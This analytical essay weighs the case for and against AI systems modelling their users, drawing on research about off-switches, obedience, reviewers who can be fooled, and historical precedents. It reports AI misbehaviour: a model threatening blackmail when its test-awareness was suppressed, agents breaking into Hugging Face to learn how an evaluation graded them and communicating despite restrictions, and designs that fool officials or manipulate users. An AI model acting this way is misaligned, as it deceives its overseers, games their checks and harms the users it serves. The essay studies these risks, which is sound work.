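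Garber and colleagues also prove that an assistant that knows everything its user knows never needs to defer to her. In some cases, giving her more information makes the best policy defer less. Full communication solves the problem. If the assistant can tell her which code it has, she can make the right decision in all four cases, and the average value rises to 2. Leaving her in control then loses no value, but this depends on the assistant being able to explain what it knows. That is easy with two types of code, but to explain a complicated plan, the assistant would need the kind of user model that Yudkowsky described.

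### Obedience and a bad model

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied the related question of when a robot should follow orders. Their robot learns what a person cares about from the orders she gives, then decides whether to obey the next one. They prove that, unless she always gives the best order, an ideal robot of this kind does better for her on average than one that always obeys. It must sometimes disobey to achieve this, because a robot that always obeys carries out all her mistaken orders.

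That result assumes the robot's model of the person is right. In their simulations, each possible action had ten features, which could stand for cost, speed or noise, for instance, and the robot estimated how much the person cared about each. When the robot's model left out some features, the robot obeyed too little and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. For example, a man might tell his cleaning robot to use its slow setting because the baby is asleep. If the robot can consider only speed and electricity, and the slow setting is worse on both, it concludes that he has made a mistake and uses the fast setting.

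Irrelevant extra features did much less harm. They made the robot somewhat too obedient, but it still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot a model that is too rich rather than one that is too simple. This weighs against trying to make AI systems safer by giving them only a crude model of people.

Milli and colleagues also suggest a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing something. The robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally, but checks whether each would make sense if it were the only order the person had ever given. If the model has the right features, nearly all of the orders should make sense. If many don't, the robot keeps obeying instead of acting on its own judgement. In the simulations, this helped when features were missing and did no harm otherwise. They conclude that robots should eventually decide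 for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

### Reviewers who can be fooled

The case against modeling people comes mainly from the safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant, who wrote in 2019 about the dangers of human models in *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of thinking as well as people can. They describe four problems and consider the loss of independent checks an important one.

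Kumar and Garrabrant imagine a city that asks an AI system to design its public transport. Officials first test the system on made-up cities, and the designs look good. A design that looks good probably is good if the system has no information about people's judgement, but a system that has learned what officials tend to approve may have produced one that only looks good. They compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, so that her marks show less about what she knows as they rise.

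Suppose the officials review 1,000 designs, half of them good, and pass 90 percent of the good ones. If they also pass 5 percent of the bad ones, 450 of the 475 designs they approve are good. If the system has learned to make bad designs look good, so that 60 percent of them pass, only 450 of the 750 approved designs are good, and the officials can trust their own approval much less.

| | Good designs passed | Bad designs passed | Share of passed designs that are good |
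| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad designs look bad | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| Bad designs look good | 450 | 300 | 60% |
| Bad designs look good, but must also pass a traffic simulation | 405 | 15 | 96% |

The last row shows another solution, in which the officials also run each design through a traffic simulation. The simulation passes 90 percent of good designs and 5 percent of bad ones, regardless of how good the designs look. This could restore an independent check without changing the system, provided the system hasn't learned to fool the simulation too. It could work at least where there is an objective measure such as travel time, but a similar simulation is hard to imagine for advice on whether to leave a husband.

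Kumar and Garrabrant admit that leaving out human models wouldn't remove this problem completely. If officials keep rejecting flawed designs and having engineers adjust the system, they may end up with one whose flaws they can't see. But they would be selecting among a few versions, while a system with a human model could search through a huge number of designs for one that people would approve.

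### Bugs, threats and minds inside the machine

The second problem they raise is that developers will make mistakes, and some mistakes are worse in a system that has information about people. If a bug leaves a system pursuing the wrong goal, it is better for that goal to concern abstract puzzles than human feelings. Their toy example is a sign error that turns a goal into its opposite.

OpenAI reported a real case later that year. It was training an early language model, GPT-2, on people's ratings when a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. The same bug reversed a second term, so the text stayed fluent. The raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write only that. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem once it had finished. The model could produce exactly what people didn't want only because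 its training contained good information about what that was.

A bug could also lead a system to hide its activity or manipulate its operators, and a good model of how they think and what they overlook would make both easier. Kumar and Garrabrant believe that only a small change would turn a system that can accurately predict people into one that uses its predictions to manipulate them.

They also worry that someone could extract concessions from a system that cares about people's welfare by threatening to hurt people. They list this as a risk from bugs, because better security might prevent it, but it seems to affect any system that cares about something. A parent's love for her child isn't a defect, but it lets a kidnapper blackmail her.

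The third problem is *mind crime*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for mistreating minds that exist inside a computer. If a system predicts how a person would react to torture by simulating her in enough detail, the simulation might suffer. The fourth is that a system may create unintended agents within itself. For example, it may need to run a planning process to predict what a clever planner will do, and that process could have its own goals. Kumar and Garrabrant think human models add only a little to this risk.

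These four problems don't all need the same remedy. Even a very simple user model creates a risk of manipulation. Mind crime requires a simulation so detailed that it might be conscious, and a system could avoid simulating people in that much detail while still predicting its users well enough to sell them things.

### The genie that doesn't think about minds

Yudkowsky had already described a system that might avoid several of these dangers. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* uses "genie" to mean an advanced AI system that carries out limited tasks for its user. A *behaviourist* genie can't model minds in more detail than its designers have allowed. It might understand materials and machines extremely well but have only a rough idea of its programmers. Its designers would hope that this limit prevents it from manipulating them, committing mind crime or modelling distant superintelligent beings,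 and makes it somewhat harder for it to improve itself.

To keep an AI system from modelling people, its designers would need to detect whenever it was doing so, including when it was modelling something that people affect. This is difficult. A system that forecasts electricity demand, for example, may need to predict that millions of people will put the kettle on at half-time in a cup final. Traffic, prices and hospital admissions also depend on what people do. Designers could approve each new subject by hand, but Arbital notes that this would take a lot of work if the system asked to model people in some new way every second.

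A sceptical comment on the same page raises two objections. The first is that people are very unlikely to give up so much usefulness for the sake of safety. The second is that a system that becomes dangerous as soon as it starts thinking about people already has a serious fault, which will probably cause trouble in some other way. The second objection seems partly right, because a system that would deceive its operators if it understood them isn't safe. But the fact that it might do harm in other ways isn't a reason to give it that understanding.

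### How much a useful system has to know

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied to Kumar and Garrabrant that a system can't be very useful without a lot of information about what people want. He measured this information in *bits*, where each bit halves the number of possible behaviours. If a system could behave in 1,024 ways and its user wants only one of them, the system needs ten bits to identify it, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A rule such as "avoid large side effects" might exclude three quarters of the possibilities, which provides two bits and leaves 256 behaviours. The system has to get the other eight bits from another source, and a system that has all ten already understands a good deal about its user.

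Kumar and Garrabrant named several safety methods that don't need human models, such as limiting a system's side effects or cutting it off from the outside world. Shah replied that these methods seem not to need information about people only because their supporters argue that they are safe, not that they are useful. Someone would have to add that information for such a system to do much good.

He could see the proposal helping in only a few situations. In one, a single developer gets so far ahead that it can accept a less useful system, and uses it to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. But that system would have to help with a plan to change the world without being able to predict how anyone would react. In another, governments agree to forbid the more useful systems. He thought the first situation very unlikely, though he accepted that researchers had neglected work on avoiding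 human models.

Others replied that human models are often implicit. A transport planner's instructions already contain information about people, such as when they go to work and how far they will walk to a bus stop. Even a rule against side effects has to distinguish breaking a vase from moving a speck of dust, because people care only about the vase. Kumar and Garrabrant had themselves noted that even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever designed them.

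A defender can answer that the proposal was meant to avoid particular dangers, not to remove every trace of humanity. A bus timetable reveals that people commute, but it would do little to help a system deceive a transport official. The information that matters most is about the people who check the system's work. If so, Shah's ten bits need not all be equally dangerous. Knowing where people want to travel helps with the design, while knowing which charts impress the officials mainly helps get it approved.

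### Systems that learned from human writing

Kumar and Garrabrant thought that an AI system trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be much less likely to develop models of people than one trained on human text and video. AI companies have mostly trained on human data, so their language models have learned a lot about people.

Developers could try to remove this knowledge by filtering the training data. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues did this with a much narrower subject, removing documents about biological weapons before training a language model. The model had little knowledge of the subject and did no worse at unrelated tasks. This remained true of its knowledge even after a fair amount of later training on such documents, but the model could use the missing information if someone put it in the prompt.

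Filtering training data would work much worse for knowledge of people than for knowledge of biological weapons. A developer can remove texts about anthrax and keep most of the data, but almost everything people write contains information about people. Users also supply the missing information whenever they describe their problems in a prompt. The paper on biological weapons therefore suggests that developers can remove dangerous specialist knowledge, such as the contents of an interrogation manual, but not a chatbot's general understanding of people.

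Removing a user model from a trained chatbot could also make it less safe, because its estimate of the user's intent can affect whether it refuses a request. Without that estimate, it would have to treat a nurse asking about a fatal dose the same way as someone who has just said he wants to die.

But parts of the proposal are still practical. Systems with a narrow task, such as scGPT, which models gene activity, can often do without information about their users. Mathematical proofs can also be checked without relying on human judgement. A program such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so a false proof can't pass by being persuasive, though people still have to check that the theorem is the one they wanted.

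It is more realistic to limit a chatbot's model of the individual user than its model of people in general. A company could let users switch off memory between conversations, or remove a customer's name and purchase history before passing her question to the chatbot. Users would lose some useful advice, but the chatbot would have less information to exploit. These limits wouldn't prevent persuasion that works on people in general, which seems to be how the AI that beat the debaters won.

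Developers can also try to stop a system's knowledge of people from spoiling their tests. When researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising that the staged email test was fake, it sometimes threatened blackmail, so Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about independent checks no longer seems hypothetical. Suppressing those signs is a crude way to make the system a behaviourist genie during a test.

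No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a general-purpose language model without models of people and measured what it lost. Until someone does, nobody will know how much less useful or how much safer such a model would be.

### The opposite proposal

*Guardian Angels*, a 2026 essay on gwern.net, proposes modelling the user as closely as possible. Each person would have a language model trained to imitate her values, preferences and personality. It would keep learning from her corrections, ask her when it was unsure, and work on her behalf, for example by screening her messages for scams. The essay argues that people will soon need such protection from hostile AI systems, and that ordinary chatbots are easy to hijack because they will obey almost anyone, whereas a model of one person would refuse to send her passwords to a stranger, as she would. The author has founded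 a company to build these systems, so he has a commercial interest in the idea.

The essay avoids some hard questions by keeping the task small. The system only has to ask one person what she wants, rather than work out what is good for everyone, and its values need to stay close to hers only for her lifetime. This resembles the off-switch game, where the human is available to answer questions.

But the essay says that such a model is trustworthy because it shares its user's values by definition, and a definition can't make that true of a real program. Digital twins have so far captured only part of what distinguishes their subjects from other people. A good twin would also be worth stealing, because a fraudster could test versions of a scam on it until one worked, much as the program that steered players in the laboratory was trained on a simulated player.

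### Knowing what users want and aiming at it

*Guardian Angels* itself warns about chatbots, "Just because the AI understands, doesn't mean it cares." Much of the disagreement over human models comes from this difference between understanding and caring. People who favour modelling usually imagine a system that aims to help and needs to know more, while their critics imagine one whose aim is slightly wrong, so that it does more damage the more it knows.

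The off-switch game can't settle this, because its rules give the robot the right aim. In the design behind the game, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes it, the robot receives its objective through the human, so it has a reason to preserve her ability to correct it. A robot with some other objective may have no such reason. Suppose the assistant in the holiday example aims only to earn commission, and receives 1 whenever a booking goes through. It has the same information about its user as before. Booking without asking is now worth 1, and asking a faultless user is worth only 0.6, because she refuses 40 percent of the time. So the assistant never asks. If the law required it to ask, it would use its knowledge of her to phrase the question so that she said yes.

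The two programs in the trust game learned from the same model of how people respond, but one exploited people's trust and the other evened out the earnings, because their training rewarded different things.

The Quanta columnist doubts that intelligence and goals can be separated this neatly. She points out that people's intelligence is bound up with their values and their social and cultural upbringing, and she expects that a generally intelligent AI system would also have to develop its own goals instead of having programmers insert them. She may be right, but a system that understands people well would not necessarily come to want what they want. A con artist's intelligence is also bound up with his values, and he may understand a lonely widow better than her children do while planning to defraud her.

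It is also hard to tell whether a chatbot aims to please a user now or to give him what he would want if he knew everything relevant, because knowledge about him can serve either aim. A chatbot that has learned that a man skips long answers might put the most important warning first, where he will see it, or last, where he probably won't. Tests that detect a user model don't distinguish between these uses of it, and his approval may not either, since he won't know about a warning he never read. A better test would use cases where the two aims call for different answers. Researchers could give the chatbot more and more information about the user and see which aim its answers move towards.

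DWIM would have done well on this test. Teitelman wrote it to help, and it deleted the wrong files because it had too little information about how his colleague worked. With more information, it would have left those files alone. The assistant that earns a commission would do badly, because each new fact about its customers would help it sell holidays to people who should have said no.

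## Whether the break is decisive

Human travel agents have long earned commission too, and a good one remembers which regular customer can't resist a sea view, yet nobody regards travel agents as a turning point in history. The argument's five premises don't show that AI is a decisive break, because all of them could be true of a system that only repeats, on a larger scale, something people have lived with for centuries.

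### What would make a break decisive

For the break to be decisive, AI would at least have to differ from earlier technology in kind, not just in degree. It would also have to take away the means by which people kept earlier technology under control, and be the first technology to do so.

A difference in degree can produce a difference in kind. If each neutron in a nuclear reactor leads to an average of 0.98 new ones, 1,000 neutrons dwindle to about 133 after 100 generations. If the average is 1.02, they multiply to about 7,245. A difference of only 4 percent determines whether the reaction dies out or keeps growing. So a critic who calls a chatbot just a cheaper, faster salesman hasn't refuted the argument that AI differs in kind from earlier technology, although its defender still has to say where the threshold is.

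A technology can become more dangerous and still be controllable. A fast car is more dangerous than a slow one, but both have brakes. A decisive break with earlier technology would be more like losing the brakes. Recommender systems already had models of their users by 2009, so user models alone can't be what makes advanced AI new.

The premises also make the comparison easy by contrasting AI with tools such as hammers. Since long before AI, people have relied on animals, employees, businesses and governments that model them, and these are harder cases for the argument.

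### Clever Hans

Around 1900, a retired Berlin schoolteacher, Wilhelm von Osten, taught arithmetic to a horse named Hans. If someone asked Hans for three plus four, he tapped his hoof seven times. In 1904 a group of experts watched him and found no trick. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask questions they couldn't answer themselves, and Hans nearly always got them wrong. He also failed when he couldn't see the questioner. Pfungst worked out that people bent forward slightly to watch the hoof and raised their heads very slightly when the taps reached the right number. Hans stopped when he saw this movement. Pfungst found it hard to stop making it himself, even once he knew about it.

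Hans meets uncomfortably many of the premises. He had information about his questioners that they lacked, and for years nobody understood what he was doing. He even gave von Osten a false belief, since von Osten never accepted Pfungst's explanation. Like a sycophantic chatbot, Hans had learned to give the answer his questioner hoped for, because that answer earned him bread and carrots.

Little harm came of it, because Hans wanted food, which von Osten was happy to give him, and he could influence only people who came to see him.

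Dogs read people well too. In 2002 Brian Hare and colleagues reported that dogs were better than chimpanzees at using human gestures to find hidden food. Dog owners usually understand their dogs fairly well, and they control the food and the lead. Over thousands of years, people mostly kept and bred the dogs that got on with them, so the two species' interests largely coincide. Where they don't and a dog bites someone, the law can make the owner pay damages.

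### Servants and advisers

A Victorian valet knew when his master drank and whom he owed money, while the master might know almost nothing about the valet. But the valet needed a good reference to get his next job, so he had a strong reason not to use what he knew against his master. Rulers had the same problem with their ministers. In *The Prince*, written around 1513, Niccolò Machiavelli advised a ruler to get rid of a minister who thinks more about his own interests than the ruler's, and to give a good one so much money and honour that he would dread any change.

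Someone who hires a lawyer or a financial adviser today relies more on law. The adviser has legal duties to her, can lose his licence, and can't stop her from getting a second opinion. These checks sometimes fail badly. Bernard Madoff defrauded investors for many years before he confessed in 2008, although an analyst had repeatedly warned the regulator about him.

Even so, the client has an advantage over a chatbot user because her adviser is human. Even if she knows no law, she has a lifetime of experience with people, and she can guess why a lawyer who charges by the hour recommends more hours. A chatbot user has no comparable experience to help her guess why a language model recommends something. She has some idea of what the company behind the model wants, but that helps only to the extent that the model does what the company wants.

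### Shops and states

A century ago, mail-order advertisers were already comparing advertisements by counting the coupons that customers sent back. This taught them about people in general, and shops later learned about individuals. In 2012 the journalist Charles Duhigg reported that the American retailer Target was estimating which of its customers were pregnant from purchases such as unscented lotion. Advertisements for baby products unsettled some women, so Target printed these advertisements next to ones for things like lawn mowers to make the choice look random.

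Target had a user model that the customer didn't know about, and it arranged its advertisements so that she wouldn't notice, all without a chatbot. But she could shop at competing stores, and the law limited what Target could claim about its nappies. Door-to-door salesmen had put people under more pressure, so in 1972 the US Federal Trade Commission adopted a rule that gives people three business days to cancel most purchases from them.

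States collect information on a larger scale, and leaving a state is much harder than changing shops. The political scientist James Scott described in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) how governments made people *legible*, or easy to identify, count and tax. In 1849, for example, the Spanish governor of the Philippines ordered families to take surnames from an official catalogue. The people recorded had little idea how officials would use the information. But they could evade a census, move to the hills or, in some countries, go to court or vote the government out.

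Scott also stressed how little officials could see. A register might contain a man's name and the size of his field, but not how he kept the soil fertile, and many grand plans failed because planners ignored such local knowledge. A state that wanted to know more had to employ people to find out. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants, and a larger number of informants. A state could therefore know a few facts about everyone, but even East Germany could afford to know a great deal about only some people.

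These precedents show that people have often depended on others who knew more about them than they knew in return. They don't show that such dependence was generally safe, because each relationship had its own checks, and East Germans had few.

### A tool in someone else's hands

Another objection is that AI is as much a tool as ever, because the power users may lose goes to the deployer. C. S. Lewis, in *The Abolition of Man* (1944), argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is the power of some people over others, with nature as the instrument. Humanity invented the aeroplane and the radio, but these made most people "the target both for bombs and for propaganda". Lewis also imagined planners who would use a perfected psychology to shape later generations. The online journal Public Discourse has suggested that Facebook's data on its users may have brought such a psychology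 quite close.

Shoshana Zuboff gave a detailed commercial version in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). She describes how companies such as Google gathered more data about users than their services needed, used it to predict what users would do, and sold the predictions to advertisers. One of her examples is Pokémon Go, a phone game in which players walk around real streets looking for virtual creatures. Businesses paid the game's maker to draw players to their doors. In Zuboff's account, the companies know a great deal about users, who know very little about the companies. This is close to premises 2, 4 and 5, with a company in place of the AI system. Zuboff blames the business model rather than the technology.

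Some of Harari's critics make the same point against him. Dialektika's *The Philosophical Misdiagnosis of AI by Yuval Noah Harari* accuses him of confusing the tool with its users and forgetting human responsibility. This criticism was stronger when ChatGPT did little except answer prompts. In *AI is not an agent*, an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, Margaryan (2025) says that seeing AI as a rival takes agency away from individuals and gives it to machines or, "more accurately", to those who design and control them.

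The objection doesn't contradict the claim about users, since a woman steered by a chatbot is no better off if a company controls it. It does more to weaken the claim that the break is decisive, because if AI only gives some people power over others, it is the same kind of technology as the aeroplane and the radio.

But the objection assumes that the deployer controls the system. The attack on Hugging Face tests this assumption, because OpenAI was running the agents and didn't want them to attack. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes how hundreds of agents got access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Other agents used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions.

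Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do, and that known methods would have prevented this attack. They add that controlling agents is not a solved problem and will take much more investment as agents become more capable. A company can therefore be responsible for what its agent does even if it didn't want the agent to do it and couldn't have stopped it, just as a dog's owner can be liable for a bite.

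The agents were attacking computers, not steering users, so the incident provides little evidence about user models. OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o is a closer case. OpenAI could withdraw the update, but it hadn't wanted the flattery, so it would be odd to describe the update's effect on users as OpenAI's power over them. The deployer objection holds for a company that knows what effect it wants and can check that it gets it. Otherwise, users may lose power that nobody else gains.

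### AI as a normal technology

Margaryan mainly argues that AI should remain a tool under human control. She says an agent acts with forethought and intention and reflects on what it does, which machines currently can't do. She also thinks the choice of words matters, because it influences what people design and which laws they pass. If people call a system an agent, they may stop asking who is responsible for it.

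This is a sensible warning, but her reasons address Harari's claim about agency, not user models. She also warns that people may become too dependent on AI tools and their built-in logic, which could reduce their autonomy. That concern is close to the conclusion she seems to reject.

Narayanan and Kapoor made a fuller case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). A technology can be "normal" in their sense and still have large effects. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan tells the interviewer, Yascha Mounk, that AI may be as transformative as electricity, but that this would take decades. Mounk replies that a change on that scale still sounds fairly abnormal.

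Their best point against the argument is that an AI system should be compared with a person who also has AI. They think that power matters more than intelligence, and that people owe their power to technology. People today are biologically much the same as their distant ancestors, but they can change the planet's climate. If a shop's chatbot knows a customer's weaknesses, she could ask a different chatbot to check its offer. Under Premise 5, the better-informed side has the advantage, and users can become better informed in this way.

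Narayanan and Kapoor also think that society already has many ways to control a technology it doesn't fully understand. A company can audit a system before use, monitor it afterwards, make its actions reversible, and give it only the access it needs for the task. After the 2010 stock market Flash Crash, in which automated trading may have played a part, regulators introduced new automatic trading halts. They add that institutions are slow to trust opaque systems when a lot is at stake. They list about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most still use simple, decades-old statistical methods.

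A program from the company Epic for predicting which hospital patients would develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, shows why more advanced tools call for caution. It seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in actual hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help predict sepsis early.

This is good evidence about hospitals and courts but weaker evidence about private conversations, because nobody has to approve a system before someone asks it whether to end a marriage. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The share of working hours suggests slow adoption at work, but it doesn't cover what people ask at home.

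Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that neither the market nor regulators dealt with social media well. Harm from a social media feed is much harder to show than harm from a self-driving car. When a car hits someone, people know which product to blame, and the company's reputation suffers at once. A chatbot that models its user is probably more like a feed than a car. If it gives a thousand people slightly worse advice than they would have got elsewhere, perhaps none of them will ever find out.

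Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interest. AI succeeded at raising money for charity in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, but this doesn't refute the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that giving away a small bonus is a poor test, since people often give to charity voluntarily. In a better test, the AI would have to talk people into seriously harming themselves, which no ethics committee would allow.

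The prediction also leaves out persuasion that changes what people believe their interests are. A persuader who can do this doesn't need to get people to act against their interests as they see them. For example, a woman who ends a good relationship after weeks of sympathetic messages from a chatbot thinks she is acting in her own interest.

Narayanan and Kapoor have changed some of their views. After the Hugging Face attack, they wrote that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. In an earlier guide on their AI as Normal Technology site, they noted that AI companions and harm from sycophantic chatbots had surprised most observers, while widely predicted dangers such as election manipulation had not occurred. They still think that people can control AI systems without first giving them the right goals. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*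 disputes both this and their claim that advanced AI will spread slowly.

Slow change wouldn't rule out a decisive break. Electricity transformed industry, even though factories took nearly 40 years to get much out of it because their owners first had to redesign them. Slow change gives people time to build new checks, so the pace matters more to whether they lose control than to whether AI is something new.

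### Two reasons to reject the word "tool"

In *Just a metatool?*, Jon Dron denies that generative AI is a tool. He defines a tool as something that a person actively uses on something else. A sponge is a tool for washing dishes, but a dishwasher is an appliance because it does the washing itself. A shepherd's commands and treats are tools, but the sheepdog isn't. Dron thinks prompts are tools in the same way, and the language model they direct does the work. He calls the model a "metatool" because it also uses software tools of its own.

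Dron cares about this because he thinks calling a chatbot a tool flatters its users. A person who has a chatbot write her essay may feel that it has extended her abilities, when she has used the chatbot's abilities in place of her own.

If he is right, AI doesn't extend people's abilities as a pen does, though it may still extend their power. A dishwasher doesn't make anyone better at washing dishes, but its owner still gets clean plates and more free time. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, also has doubts about the definition. For example, Dron counts only the pen as a tool, and Downes asks whether pen and paper together are one too.

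Dron says that a generative AI system acts on its user's intentions and not its own. But he also says that Amazon's search is designed to push what Amazon wants to sell, and that if it is anyone's tool, it is Amazon's. A chatbot with advertising could easily come to serve the company that runs it in the same way.

L. M. Sacasas gives a different reason in *Your AI Is Not a Tool* (2026). He calls AI an environment that changes its users from the inside, however carefully they use it. People can't step outside an environment as easily as they can put down a hammer. Sacasas draws on the social critic Ivan Illich, who came to think that around the middle of the twentieth century the age of tools had given way to an age of systems. In his earlier work, Illich had asked whether the user controls the tool or the tool and its creator control the user, as Brake recalls in *The Anti-conviviality of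 Generative AI*.

Sacasas's evidence that careful users lose their judgement is thin. It includes a message from an employee of a very large company, who thinks the teams using AI most carefully are losing the ability to recognise a good option, and a lunch with a computer scientist who had noticed something similar in himself. Sacasas also wants people to train their perception, but as one reader of his newsletter, The Convivial Society, pointed out, it is unclear how training could help if AI changes even the most disciplined users.

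Dron and Sacasas both support the argument, but their views are hard to combine. Dron thinks that AI is new, but he doesn't know whether it is bad for people. Sacasas thinks that users lose control, but he says the same of smartphones and social media, and Illich dated the change to before most people had seen a computer. If Illich is right, the decisive break happened decades ago and didn't depend on machines that understood their users.

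### One adviser with millions of clients

A defender of the argument can accept most of these precedents and still say that AI crosses a threshold. Hans could read whoever stood in front of him, and a valet knew one household. Target knew a little about millions of customers. One AI system can talk to millions of people at any hour and adjust its answers to each of them.

The threshold may be one of cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a con artist needs five hours to learn about someone and win her trust, and that his time is worth £20 an hour. One target in 50 falls for it and pays him £2,000, so he takes in £40 per target on average but spends £100, a loss of £60. If an AI system could do the same work for £1, with no more skill and the same success rate, he would make £39 per target and would profit from trying it on everyone. People who had been safe because nobody had time to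 deceive them would no longer be safe.

Hackenburg and colleagues similarly warn that AI could remove the shortage of human workers that has limited scams and disinformation. But lower costs also help users, so they don't determine who gains power. A tenant who couldn't pay a lawyer for five hours can now get some advice about her lease for almost nothing, while her landlord could always afford a lawyer.

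The second half of the reply is that people designed the old checks for human advisers.

| Check | How it restrains a human adviser | What changes with a chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared interests | He may depend on a few clients and suffer if they do badly | The company needs users as a group but hardly notices losing one |
| Law | A court can question him and a regulator can ban him | The company can be liable, but the harm may be hard to trace and nobody may have intended it |
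| Reputation | Clients compare their experiences of him | Each client may get different treatment, though news of a scandal spreads worldwide |
| Exit | She can see someone else | She can switch, but loses what the system has learned about her |
| Limited time | He gets tired, forgets things and goes home | The system is available day and night |

The American rule on door-to-door sales gives a customer who has bought an encyclopaedia, for example, three days to cancel. It works because the salesman leaves, so she can think, talk to her husband and reconsider whether she needs it. If she bought it on a chatbot's advice, she may spend those three days asking the same chatbot whether she made the right choice.

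Evidence supports parts of this reply. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, and models can already infer some of people's traits very cheaply. In the first two studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, none of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the AI's average. Among people who had opposed a policy beforehand, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

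Other parts are forecasts. The AI in those studies won mainly by supplying more information, so the studies don't show that one system could steer millions of people by modelling them individually. No published study has followed a large group of users for years to see whether a chatbot with long memories of them gains influence that a new one lacks. The claim that the old checks will fail is also a forecast, since lawmakers have adapted them before, though often late.

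Serving millions of people with a single system can also spread mistakes more widely but make them faster to correct. A human adviser who starts giving bad advice may harm dozens of clients, while a faulty chatbot update can reach every user on the same day. But the company can withdraw that update from everyone within days, and no regulator could correct every flattering salesman in a country that quickly.

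Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. An inspector with access to a chatbot could check for this in a way that was never possible with human advisers, by running the same conversation a thousand times and changing only the system's model of the user, much as Pfungst changed only what Hans's questioners knew. If the chatbot's advice about an expensive subscription changed when the user seemed lonely, the company would have to explain why.
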